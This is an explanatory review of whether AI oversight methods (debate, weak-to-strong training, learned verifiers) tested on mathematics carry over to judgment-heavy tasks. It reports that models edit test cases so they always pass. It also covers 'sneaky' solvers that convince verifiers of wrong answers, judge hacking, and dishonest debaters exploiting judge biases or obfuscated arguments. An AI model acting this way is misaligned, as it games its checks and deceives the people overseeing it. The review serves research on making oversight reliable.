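# Whether AI oversight methods validated on mathematics hold up on open-ended and value-laden tasks

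## The four oversight methods and why they are tested on mathematics

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that their supervisors cannot fully check. Developers train language models largely by reward: a model produces an answer, a person or another model scores it, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more frequent. When people supply the scores, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it works well as long as those people can tell good answers from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), an OpenAI study, gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. Reviewers could not reliably tell whether such a program follows the user's intentions or is safe to run, but they would still have to score it for training.

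In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk on experiments at OpenAI, Leike (2024) reduces the problem to a yes-or-no labeling task for which nobody has the true labels, such as whether a statement is true, which of two replies is better, or whether an AI agent harmed someone during a long task. Developers can use AI to help the supervisor give better labels, as in debate and learned verifiers. Alternatively, they can train the model on the labels the supervisor can already give and rely on it to generalize beyond them, as in weak-to-strong training and easy-to-hard generalization.

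Researchers have tested these methods mostly on mathematics and other checkable tasks, where an answer key, a test suite or a proof checker can score the output. Developers want to use them on judgment-heavy tasks, where there is no agreed answer key and quality depends on expert judgment or values. Much of the literature calls these tasks "fuzzy". For all four methods, researchers don't yet know how well results on checkable tasks predict results on judgment-heavy ones.

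### How the methods work

Debate sets two models against each other before a judge, the person or model that decides whether an answer is good. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the idea in 2018. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, used it to train a model on competition mathematics. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human scorer.) One copy of the model, "Alice", writes a solution, and another, "Bob", writes a short critique of it. A smaller, fixed model reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. If six of the eight votes favor Alice, Alice receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob 0.25, and training updates the model in both roles. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in a blog post with the same title that users would see only Alice's first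 answer. The rest of the exchange exists to make the reward accurate.

Other experiments assign each debater a side. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave one debater a true statement to defend and the other a false one, and asked the judge which was true. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one assigned statement, true or false, while the judge asks it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in much the same position as the judge in consultancy. These experiments measure how often the judge picks the true statement, and no model is trained in them.

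In weak-to-strong training, a weak model labels the data used to train a stronger one. For example, the task might be to decide whether a proposed solution to a problem is correct. Experimenters first train a small model on solutions with true labels. They then have it label a new batch of solutions, and train a large model only on these labels, including the mistaken ones. The large model might learn to copy the mistakes, but Burns and colleagues hoped it would do better. They reasoned that a strong model already has a good internal representation of the task from its earlier training, so the labels need only elicit it.

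In easy-to-hard generalization, developers train a model on labels that are correct but cover only part of the task. For example, a teacher might reliably mark a model's answers to grade-school word problems, and developers would train on those marks alone. They would then rely on the model to do as well on olympiad problems, which the teacher cannot mark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, discusses a more ambitious use, in which developers train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it thereby learns to design new experiments that reveal whether an AI system is honest.

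A learned verifier is a model trained to score answers or single steps of reasoning. Leike describes an OpenAI experiment that trained three models on grade-school mathematics. An honest solver was trained to reach the right answer, a "sneaky" solver was trained to write a convincing wrong one, and a small verifier was trained on the true answers to tell right from wrong. Both solvers were rewarded for convincing the verifier. After such training, a verifier can score answers to problems that aren't in the answer key, and developers can use its score as a reward or to pick the best of several attempts. Where no right answer exists, developers usually substitute a reward model, which learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs of them.

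### Measuring a method and its judge

Many of these experiments report a single number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In weak-to-strong training, the floor is the weak model's accuracy, and the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on true labels. Suppose the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 72% after training on the weak model's labels and 80% after training on true labels. The PGR is then (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6. A PGR of 0 means that the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it did as well as it would have with true labels.

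However, studies choose different floors, and this choice can change the share of the gap recovered more than the oversight method does. Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the gap. Their floor is the best accuracy of a model trained with the same judge but no critic (72.6%), their ceiling comes from training on the true answers (77.3%), and debate peaked at 74.7%. The judge model scored 66.7% when it solved the problems itself. Using that score as the floor, which is closer to the convention of Burns and colleagues, the same debate run recovers 76% of the gap and the run without a critic recovers 56%.

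A judge can err in two directions, so its mistakes need a count of their own. Suppose it examines 100 answers, of which 60 are correct:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 60 correct answers | 54 (true positives) | 6 (false negatives) |
| 40 wrong answers | 12 (false positives) | 28 (true negatives) |

The judge accepts 54 of 60 correct answers, a true-positive rate of 90%, and 12 of 40 wrong answers, a false-positive rate of 30%. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) includes an example of a false positive on a grade-school problem. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The judge accepted the model's solution, which correctly found 5, 8 and 28 but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

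False positives are especially harmful in training, because each one rewards the model for a wrong answer. The model can then raise its score by producing more of the wrong answers that the judge accepts, which researchers call judge hacking. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this problem. A judge that accepted all 100 answers above would be right 60 times despite a false-positive rate of 100%. Kenton and colleagues therefore use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines all four cells of the table. It is 1 for a perfect judge and, by convention, 0 for one that accepts everything. The judge in the table scores 0.62.

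### Mathematics as a test bed

Computing these rates requires ground truth, meaning a correct answer known independently of the judge. In an earlier talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) listed three properties of a good test task: it comes from the real world, it is too hard for people to judge unaided, and it has ground truth. Real tasks rarely have all three, because work that people cannot judge seldom comes with an answer key. Mathematics gets around this problem because an answer key exists and the experimenter can hide it from the supervisor.

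*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) compares testing oversight on mathematics to testing in a wind tunnel. A model judge sees the problem and the proposed solution but not the reference answer, so it has to assess the solution much as it would an essay. The experimenters use the reference answers only to count the judge's errors. Kenton and colleagues note that a developer who had those answers would train on them directly, but the experiment models the case where nobody has them. Rajput and colleagues answer the objection that mathematics is not a fuzzy task by saying that a judge without the reference answer accepts convincing wrong reasoning and rejects unusual correct reasoning, which are the errors they want to study. They did not run the same test on an inherently fuzzy task.

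A program can also check final answers in mathematics almost instantly, so Wang could test each model on 200 fresh problems every five or ten training steps and track its accuracy as the judge's approval rose.

Even in mathematics, the gold label, which is the label an experiment treats as correct, can differ from ground truth. Wang checked 300 answers that the judge had accepted but the scoring program had marked wrong, and found that the program had misread 17 of them. Kenton and colleagues score only the final answer, so a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning counts as a success.

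### From mathematics to questions of value

A competition math problem has one right answer, so a program can check a response by comparing it with that answer. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) calls such tasks fully verifiable. It distinguishes them from ideally verifiable tasks, where a checker can confirm a proposed solution, and from unverifiable tasks, for which no efficient checker exists.

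Coding tasks have no unique answer, since countless programs can do the same job, and developers check programs with tests that sample their behavior. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) reports that AI systems in slightly faulty training environments often edit the test cases so that they always pass. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that a coding agent should write maintainable code, which passing the tests does not establish. A formal proof gives a stronger guarantee than tests, but *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) cautions that a proof checker confirms only that a solution meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong.

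Factual questions about the world often take a lot of work to check. Carro and colleagues asked judges about little-known developments such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Each question had a true answer, but the researchers had to assemble all 100 pairs of true and false statements by hand. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) similarly contrasts mathematics and engineering, where solvers and unit tests give fast feedback, with fields such as healthcare, which depend on slow and expensive graders.

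People are less likely to agree on the right answer in chat preference tasks. The gold label typically records which of two replies someone preferred, and someone else might have chosen the other. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports PGR for chat preference alongside PGR for checking mathematics and code. The formula is the same in each case, but it measures progress toward correct answers on mathematics and toward agreement with the annotators on chat.

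Even experts often disagree on questions of research judgment. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding how relevant an experiment on one AI model is to whether another model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Reasonable experts may disagree about that, and experts who do agree can all be wrong, as nineteenth-century physicists were about the aether, the medium that supposedly carried light. Questions of value are even harder to settle, since people can accept all the same facts and weigh the outcomes differently.

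A task can be easy to supervise even without an answer key. Nearly everyone can recognize a bus in a photograph, for example, though few could write down a rule for doing so. Bowkis and colleagues also count writing as easy to supervise, and reserve "hard-to-supervise" for tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. On their view, a method could succeed on essays and still fail on research.

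### How success could fail to carry over

An oversight method may depend on something that only checkable tasks provide. Debate helps a judge when a critic can point to one faulty step, such as a wrong sum, and the judge can confirm the fault. Bowkis and colleagues object that a research question breaks down into smaller questions that still call for judgment, and that the answers do not combine by deduction like the steps of a proof. If ten papers rest on the same mistaken assumption, a judge who counts them as independent evidence will be far too confident. The other methods have different requirements. A verifier must have trustworthy labels to learn from, and weak-to-strong training assumes that the strong model already represents the right concept.

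A method could also perform better on other tasks than on the ones used to test it. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment had to rule on the final answer, so finding a flawed step was not enough, and it might have had to solve the whole problem again. The experiment may therefore understate how well debate works on tasks where one confirmed flaw decides the outcome.

The supervisor's errors may also change from random to systematic, meaning that they run in the same direction across a whole class of cases. If a labeler mislabels one answer in five at random, a model with enough examples can still learn the correct pattern, because it dominates the data. But a labeler who always approves of confident answers teaches the model to sound confident. In a related result for a simple class of learners, Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that the student filters out the part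 of a supervisor's error that it cannot represent and inherits all of the part that it can. Adding supervisors may not fix this, because comparing their labels reveals only the errors on which they differ.

Model judges make systematic errors on mathematics too, so the contrast is one of degree. But Burns and colleagues warn that weak models may err in different ways from people. For example, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that in 121 of 196 written responses, human judges sided with the debater whose argument exploited a bias. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training can make the problem worse, because optimizing for human approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.

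Without an answer key, a failure may also go unnoticed. Rajput and colleagues repeatedly retrained a small model on corrections to the answers that a checking model had rejected. The checker's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3%, while the true rate reached 32%. On a judgment-heavy task, the developers would have seen only the checker's estimate. They also could not have gone back to the best earlier version of the model, because, as Kenton and colleagues point out, identifying it requires labels. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, in place of ground truth on fuzzy tasks, but this would not reveal errors that it shared with the judge used in training.

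## What theory predicts about supervision without an answer key

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) first made the case for debate mathematically in *AI safety via debate*, asking what a judge with limited time could decide by watching two much more capable debaters. They argued that a debate can settle a question whose full explanation is far too long for the judge to read, because the debaters only have to examine the point they disagree on.

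One of their examples is counting the prime numbers in a huge range. In a small version, Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are really six. She must then say how many lie in each half. Her two figures have to add up to seven, so at least one is false. She gives four for 1–8, which is right, and three for 9–16, which contains only 11 and 13. Bob points to the upper half. Alice splits it into one prime in 9–12 and two in 13–16, and Bob points to 13–16. After two more rounds, Alice is claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 × 5. Each round halves the range, so about thirty rounds would be enough for a billion numbers. If Alice gives the true count at the start, Bob never has a half with a false count to point to.

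The general theorem describes how the questions a judge can settle depend on the help it gets. A judge working alone can settle only questions it can solve quickly. If a single model supplies a solution, the judge can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. With a debate, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomical amount of time. One example is finding perfect play in a board game of limited length. The proof is short because any PSPACE problem can be rewritten as a game in which the answer is yes if Alice has a move such that, whatever Bob replies, she has another good move, and so on until they reach a position that a fast algorithm can score.

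Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and do not expect real models to solve all of PSPACE. Their practical proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say has to be tested in each setting.

### The assumptions behind the theorem

The most important assumption is that the judge gets the final step right. In the prime-counting debate, that step is a small piece of arithmetic. On a judgment-heavy task, the judge might have to decide whether a study's sample was representative, or whether a benefit is worth a risk. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. If both debaters assume a premise that the judge rejects, the judge may reject a sound argument. Irving and colleagues expected debate to work above some threshold of judging ability, but did not know whether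 people are above it.

The theorem also needs a rule for combining the parts of an answer. Alice's counts must add up, and the judge can check the addition. Irving and colleagues say that debate handles several lines of evidence perfectly when they combine by a simple operation like addition, but may not do so in general. Chance makes combining the parts harder, because in a simulation with random events, a dishonest debater could choose a sequence in which every step is plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. A forecast of a policy's effects could mislead a judge in the same way. In formal reasoning, a judge can also check whether an inference follows a rule without understanding all its terms, which is rarely possible with informal arguments.

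Finally, the theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Real models have to learn the game, and Irving and colleagues describe how training could cycle. Once both debaters become honest, they could forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose. Lying would then become a winning strategy again, and developers without an answer key might not notice.

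### How many facts the judge needs

A debate must also be long enough to bring out the facts that matter. Kovařík and Carey (2019) studied this in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, using a simple model called feature debate. In this model, the world is a list of facts, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. Two debaters, who both know every fact, each give an answer and then take turns revealing one fact at a time. The judge updates correctly on everything revealed, and the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins. The judge can check any one fact, which is enough to deter false statements, so debaters can mislead only by choosing which facts to reveal.

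Kovařík and Carey prove that the true answer wins the debate if it depends on no more facts than there are rounds, because an honest debater can then reveal all of them without help. With fewer rounds, the error can be large. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of ten fair coins landed heads, and the debate has only nine rounds. The honest debater can reveal only nine coins. If the opponent answered "fifty-fifty" and spends all its turns on irrelevant facts, one coin stays hidden, the judge's belief stays at exactly 50%, and the opponent wins.

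Most questions are less fragile than this one because a few facts usually bring the judge close to the correct answer. But on tasks that depend heavily on judgment, nobody knows in advance how many facts matter, and real judges do not weigh every fact correctly. Kovařík and Carey give the choice between two immigration policies as an example of a debate in which a compelling lie might defeat the correct answer.

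### Obfuscated arguments

A dishonest debater can also exploit its opponent's limited computing power. In the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes described in 2020, the dishonest debater gives a long argument for a false conclusion, with a flaw its opponent cannot find. The honest debater may know the conclusion is false, but has to name the faulty step to win. If a hundred steps look equally sound, a guess has a one in a hundred chance of being right. The judge cannot reject every long argument in which nobody finds a flaw, because that would also reject sound ones. The problem can arise even in mathematics. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) mentions a debater who breaks a simple arithmetic claim into sub-claims about discrete logarithms, which can be infeasible to compute.

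*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives protocols in which the debater with the correct answer can expect the larger reward even with limited computing time, but they work for a narrower class of problems. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate to cover more problems. A prover model breaks its claim into sub-claims, and an estimator model gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks the sub-claim for which it predicts the estimator's probability is furthest off, and the two models repeat the process on that sub-claim until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to decide.

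The estimator can rate each of the hundred steps 99% likely to be true without finding the flaw. If the prover does not know where the flaw is either, it cannot exploit the estimator's ignorance. But if the conclusion requires all hundred steps and the estimator treats them as independent, these ratings imply only a 37% chance that the conclusion is true. Ratings of 100% would make it certain, so an error of one percentage point per step can change the verdict. The protocol's guarantee therefore covers only "stable" arguments, in which small changes to the steps' probabilities do not overturn the conclusion.

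One way to make an argument stable is to support each sub-claim with several pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a post by a self-described outsider to the field, points out that this works only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol cannot verify independence by consulting the judge. This is a serious gap for research questions, where papers are often not independent.

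*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* replaces the estimator with a simpler rule. Alice breaks her claim into parts, and Bob either challenges one of them or shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose a claim is true if most of the 99 papers on it are correct and support it, and Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false, no more than 49 do, so she has misreported at least 17 of her 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and has about a one-in-four chance of exposing an error. After ten independent tries, his chance is about 94%. If Alice says only 50 papers support the claim, a single misreported paper could overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. He can instead object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses.

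When the sub-claims need further debate, Bob's chance of success shrinks at each level. If his chance is one in four per level, it falls to 1 in 1,024 after five levels, so the debaters must repeat the debate thousands of times. That is still much less work than checking 99 sub-claims at every level, which would take about 9.5 billion checks.

Rejecting sensitive arguments makes sense when every step relies on fallible judgment, but it also excludes close calls. If the case for a policy only narrowly outweighs the case against it, an honest Alice may have no stable argument and would then lose despite being right. The paper proves that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, asking for verdicts without assuming anything about how people reach them.

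### Training models on prover-estimator debate

The guarantee for prover-estimator debate has another weakness. Every dishonest strategy has a winning reply, but that reply may depend on the strategy in complicated ways, so training may not find it. In the newer protocol, honest play is the best strategy whatever the opponent does, which should make it easier to learn.

Guan and Hou tested whether models could learn the earlier protocol. They used multiple-choice questions with known answers about long passages. The prover and the estimator both started as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small language model, and stronger models judged the final claims by majority vote. For up to 100 rounds, Guan and Hou trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities and rewarded the prover for finding the estimator's mistakes and for reaching correct answers.

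Neither model clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward remained mostly negative. In a sample debate from a 3-billion-parameter version, the prover's sub-claims drifted from the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it had the passage. Training an 8-billion-parameter version for 120 rounds took four days and did not fix the problem.

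Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives do not turn into behavior that models can learn, and argue that scale alone does not explain the failure. Their evidence is weak. The prover hardly changed from its starting point, so the experiment is little evidence of what a capable prover would do under the same incentives. Their abstract describes agents exploiting the estimator's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with a prover that barely learned. Guan and Hou also used shallow debates and did not test obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol was designed to solve. Still, the assumptions about stable sub-claims, accurate probabilities and reliable final verdicts all failed on a reading task, and they would probably be harder to meet on a task that relies heavily on judgment.

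When debate helps, the reason may differ from the one the theory gives. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* reports that, with a fixed judge, consultancy became less accurate as the model arguing grew more capable, while debate did not. But debate was barely better than combining the same judge's verdicts on random parts of the image. The opponent seemed to help mainly by limiting judge hacking, rather than by leading the judge through a problem it couldn't solve alone.

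### Systematic errors and juries

If judges make random mistakes, a protocol can ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. Repetition does not help with systematic errors, because the judges keep giving the same wrong answer, so the debate has to reach its conclusion through other questions. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, proposes a way to do this when people are wrong on a small share of questions but nobody knows which ones. If the share is 1%, one debater, Bob, may overrule the judge on up to 1% of questions. The other debater, Alice, can then win only with an argument that would still hold if the judge were wrong on any 1% of them, at least if the debaters have unlimited computing power.

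It is hard to decide which questions the 1% refers to. A judge who is wrong on 1% of everyday questions might be wrong on nearly all the questions that come up in a debate, because a dishonest debater gains by steering toward questions the judge gets wrong. A commenter on the post asks how anyone could measure the error rate without ground truth. The post's author replies that larger teams of experts with more time could supply better answers. The author also suggests raising the assumed error rate until the system stops making useful progress, then lowering it slightly. That would show how cautious developers can be, but not how often people are wrong.

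Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) analyze the same weakness in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of the paper, systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and a diverse jury might reduce the risk. A debater who relies on one judge's blind spot would then have to persuade judges without it. If most jurors share the bias, a majority vote preserves it, and adding similar jurors does not help. Voudouris and colleagues also argue that a jury must be accurate on the worst claims a debater could steer it toward, a much stricter test than average accuracy.

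This follows from the Condorcet jury theorem, an old result about voting. If jurors err independently and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. But *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (2022) stresses that the result "rests on a knife's edge". If each juror is right 70% of the time, five jurors reach the right verdict 84% of the time, and 101 jurors almost always do. On a question where each juror is right only 40% of the time, five jurors reach the right verdict 32% of the time, and 101 jurors about 2%. A jury could have a good overall record and still be almost certain to fail on the questions that a debater chooses.

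Mixing models may not be enough to make their errors independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of repeated judges from one model family, and juries that mixed families also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. Juries of people face a further problem on questions of value. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list contested values separately from biased judgment among the obstacles to human supervision. The jury theorem assumes a correct verdict. If jurors disagree because they have different values, a larger jury gives a better estimate of what the majority prefers, but it does not settle whose values are right.

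### Learning from a weak supervisor's labels

The difference between random and systematic errors matters just as much when a strong model trains on a weak supervisor's labels. Irving and colleagues noted in 2018 that a model fitted to human answers can improve on them only by removing random errors.

Suppose a supervisor marks 1,000 answers as right or wrong, and 200 of the marks are mistaken. The answers fall into five kinds of 200 each, and within each kind the answers are either all right or all wrong. The strong model can recognize the kinds but cannot memorize individual answers. If the mistakes are spread evenly across the kinds, each kind has 160 correct marks and 40 mistaken ones. The model then fits the marks best by following the majority within each kind, which gives the correct verdict on all 1,000 answers.

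Now suppose that all 200 mistakes are of one kind, such as confidently worded wrong answers that the supervisor always marks as right. The model fits the marks best if it learns this exception too. It then agrees with every mark but is right on only 800 answers. With 10,000 answers and the same pattern of errors, it would still be right on only 80%.

| | Mistakes scattered at random | Mistakes fill one kind |
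|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Model's agreement with the supervisor | 80% | 100% |
| Model's accuracy | 100% | 80% |
| Performance gap recovered, with a ceiling of 100% | 1 | 0 |

Without an answer key, a developer would see only how often the model agrees with the supervisor, so the worse model would look better. If the supervisor mislabels more than half of the examples of a recognizable kind, the model that best fits the labels gets every example of that kind wrong. A real model might avoid this if it already represents the true rule and training stops before it learns the supervisor's error, but the labels do not favor the true rule.

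The theory of weak-to-strong training makes the same distinction more precise. Li and Cai's result, that a student inherits only the errors it can represent, is easiest to see when the labels are numerical scores and the student makes a least-squares fit using a fixed set of features. With enough data, and if the student's features can express the true scores, the mean squared errors satisfy

student's error = supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor

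For example, if the supervisor's error is 10 and the disagreement between student and supervisor is 7, the student's error is 3. A more capable student may reproduce more of the supervisor's error, because it can represent the supervisor's biases in more detail.

Experimenters can measure the disagreement without ground truth, so they can use the formula to estimate how much the student has improved on a task with no answer key. This works only if the student can express the true scores. If it cannot, some of the disagreement comes from the student's own mistakes, and subtracting it makes the student look better than it is. On mathematics, experimenters can test whether the student can express the true scores by training it on true labels and measuring its accuracy, but they have no true labels for a judgment-heavy task.

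## How correct labels are made for judgment-heavy tasks

Researchers need gold labels to measure a judge's errors, on judgment-heavy tasks as much as in mathematics. Judgment-heavy tasks have no answer key, so researchers use a substitute, such as expert opinion or the later success of an idea. No substitute measures exactly whether an answer is good, so a supervisor can match the labels without supervising well.

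### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed an approach called sandwiching. It uses a model that has more knowledge of the task than a group of non-experts but less than a group of experts. The non-experts use some oversight method to get good work out of the model without help from the experts, who then grade the result. For example, if non-experts supervise a medical model well, they should end up with advice that doctors would endorse.

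Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran an early version at Anthropic in 2022, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered multiple-choice questions, some on specialist subjects and some about long passages that they had only a few minutes to read. They could discuss each question with a chat model that was often wrong. With its help, they did substantially better than they did alone, and better than the model alone.

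These questions came with an answer key, which made the experiment easy to score but also made it more like a test on checkable tasks. On a judgment-heavy task, the experts' opinions would have to be the key. If the experts shared a mistaken assumption, they would give a lower score to any supervisor who recognized the mistake. Sandwiching is also a weak test of whether a method can correct biases that experts and non-experts share, because the two groups differ mainly in what they know. It also can't test the supervision of a model that outperforms every available expert, which is the case scalable oversight is ultimately meant to handle.

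### Model verdicts, rubrics and planted flaws

Expert time is expensive, so researchers often use a model's verdict as the gold label. This makes sense only if the model is more capable than the supervisor under test or has information the supervisor lacks. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used extra information to pick out good AI safety research proposals from thousands that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. A frontier model rated each proposal's similarity to 93 proposals by professional researchers, and the proposal's highest rating served as an estimate of its quality. Opus had seen summaries of only two of the 93 when it wrote each proposal.

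This label measures resemblance to research people have already thought of. Baig and colleagues believe selecting for this resemblance improved the proposals, but acknowledge that it also made them less novel. Some training studies likewise use a stronger model as the gold standard for a weaker judge, even though the two models may make the same errors.

Specialists can also agree in advance on what a good answer should contain. HealthBench, a test OpenAI published in 2025, has 5,000 conversations about health. Physicians wrote a list of criteria for each one, such as telling the user to seek emergency care, and a model checks which criteria a response meets. It is easier to agree on whether a response mentions emergency care than on whether it is good overall. However, the score covers only the listed criteria, so a response could meet most of them and still be dangerous because of an error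 nobody anticipated. The physicians also had to decide how many points each criterion was worth, and the scoring treats those value judgments as fixed.

Experimenters can be sure that an answer contains an error if they put it there themselves. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI had people write deliberately misleading summaries. Critiques written by a model then helped other people find the flaws. Experimenters can count how many planted flaws a reviewer misses, but they can't count false alarms as easily, because a reviewer who objects to something else may be right. Planted flaws may also differ from those a model produces itself, especially after training that rewards it for passing review. Saunders and colleagues found that critiques also helped with naturally occurring flaws, but people had to decide what counted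 as one.

### Outcomes that arrive later

Some judgments are predictions, and an experimenter can wait to see whether they come true. Several groups have tried this with research taste, the ability to choose promising problems and experiments. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) used the speed at which a paper gathers citations as the label. Frontier models ranked summaries of papers in pairs and predicted citation speed badly. Citations also depend on fashion and on how well known the authors are, and Mahajan and colleagues suspect that citation speed is a flawed measure of taste.

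Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals using only literature available in 2025. They measured how closely the proposals matched what researchers in the same four fields published in 2026. The models did about as well as human researchers at predicting broad directions but much worse on concrete approaches. Because this label measures how well a model anticipates a field, a popular dead end would score higher than an excellent idea that nobody pursued in 2026.

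*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tied the label more directly to results. In each of eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model designs experiments, a separate coding model runs them, and the first model uses the results to decide what to try next. By this measure, a model that reaches an expert's score with half the experimental computing has twice the expert's taste. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each task, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

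Even when results are measured, the conclusion depends on the choice of score. Sherburn found that the efficiency of frontier models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, much faster than before, but their final performance on the same tasks doubled only every 14.6 months and did not accelerate. TasteVal also sets the problem in advance, so it does not test whether a model can tell which problems are worth solving.

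Experts' ratings of an idea can change once someone has carried it out. In a 2024 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, language researchers rated a model's research ideas as more novel than human experts' ideas. In a follow-up, *The ideation–execution gap* (2025), 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea, and reviewers rated the finished projects. Ratings of the model's ideas fell much further than ratings of the human ideas, which erased the model's lead. Testing a judge against the original ratings would have rewarded it for preferring ideas that turned out to be no better. The later ratings were still opinions, but reviewers could base them on completed experiments.

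### Questions without a right answer

No later outcome can settle a disagreement that is purely about values. An experimenter who labels one side correct would penalize a judge for disagreeing with that choice. The alternative is to make "indeterminate" the correct label and score a judge as right when it declines to pick a winner.

In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), Nino Scherrer and colleagues gave models 687 moral scenarios with an obvious answer, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to tell a white lie. Most models chose the commonsense action in the obvious cases and expressed uncertainty in the ambiguous ones, but some had clear preferences even there.

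A label of "ambiguous" can mean that neither option is better, that the labelers lacked information, or that they hadn't thought long enough. In the last two cases, a judge that reached a firm conclusion might be right. A judge could get a perfect score on the ambiguous cases by never choosing an option, so the test needs clear cases as well.

### TASTE

TASTE, short for AI Safety Taste Evaluation, tests whether models prefer the same research proposals as experienced AI safety researchers. Much of this research concerns future systems, so experimenters cannot simply wait and see which proposal was better. Baig and colleagues conclude that human judgment has to serve as ground truth on the tasks that are hardest to verify, and they looked for cases where researchers agree.

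The team started with 93 professional proposals from a four-month research fellowship at Anthropic. Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated these proposals, and the team added some questions of its own. The model then wrote new proposals to answer the questions. After several rounds of selection, 45 questions remained, each with three short proposals.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and reported their confidence. Four of them scored each proposal individually, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion.

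To turn these scores into labels, Baig and colleagues looked for pairs of proposals that the same researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence about both. They treated the higher-scoring proposal as the correct answer. This produced 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92.

The labels could still reflect one person's idiosyncrasies, so the team compared them with the scores of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion:

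| Preferences compared | Agreement with other researchers |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| The final TASTE pairs | 77% |

Discussion helped only when the researchers were strongly confident. Across all their preferences, they agreed with outsiders about as often as chance would predict, both before and after discussion. The 77% therefore applies to unusually clear comparisons and is weak evidence of how reliably researchers judge proposals in general. Two of the ten researchers also provided 65 of the 92 labels (38 and 27), while four provided none.

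Recordings of the discussions help explain why the researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize. Experiments might eventually settle those disagreements. In another 21%, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, which no experiment could settle. In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal.

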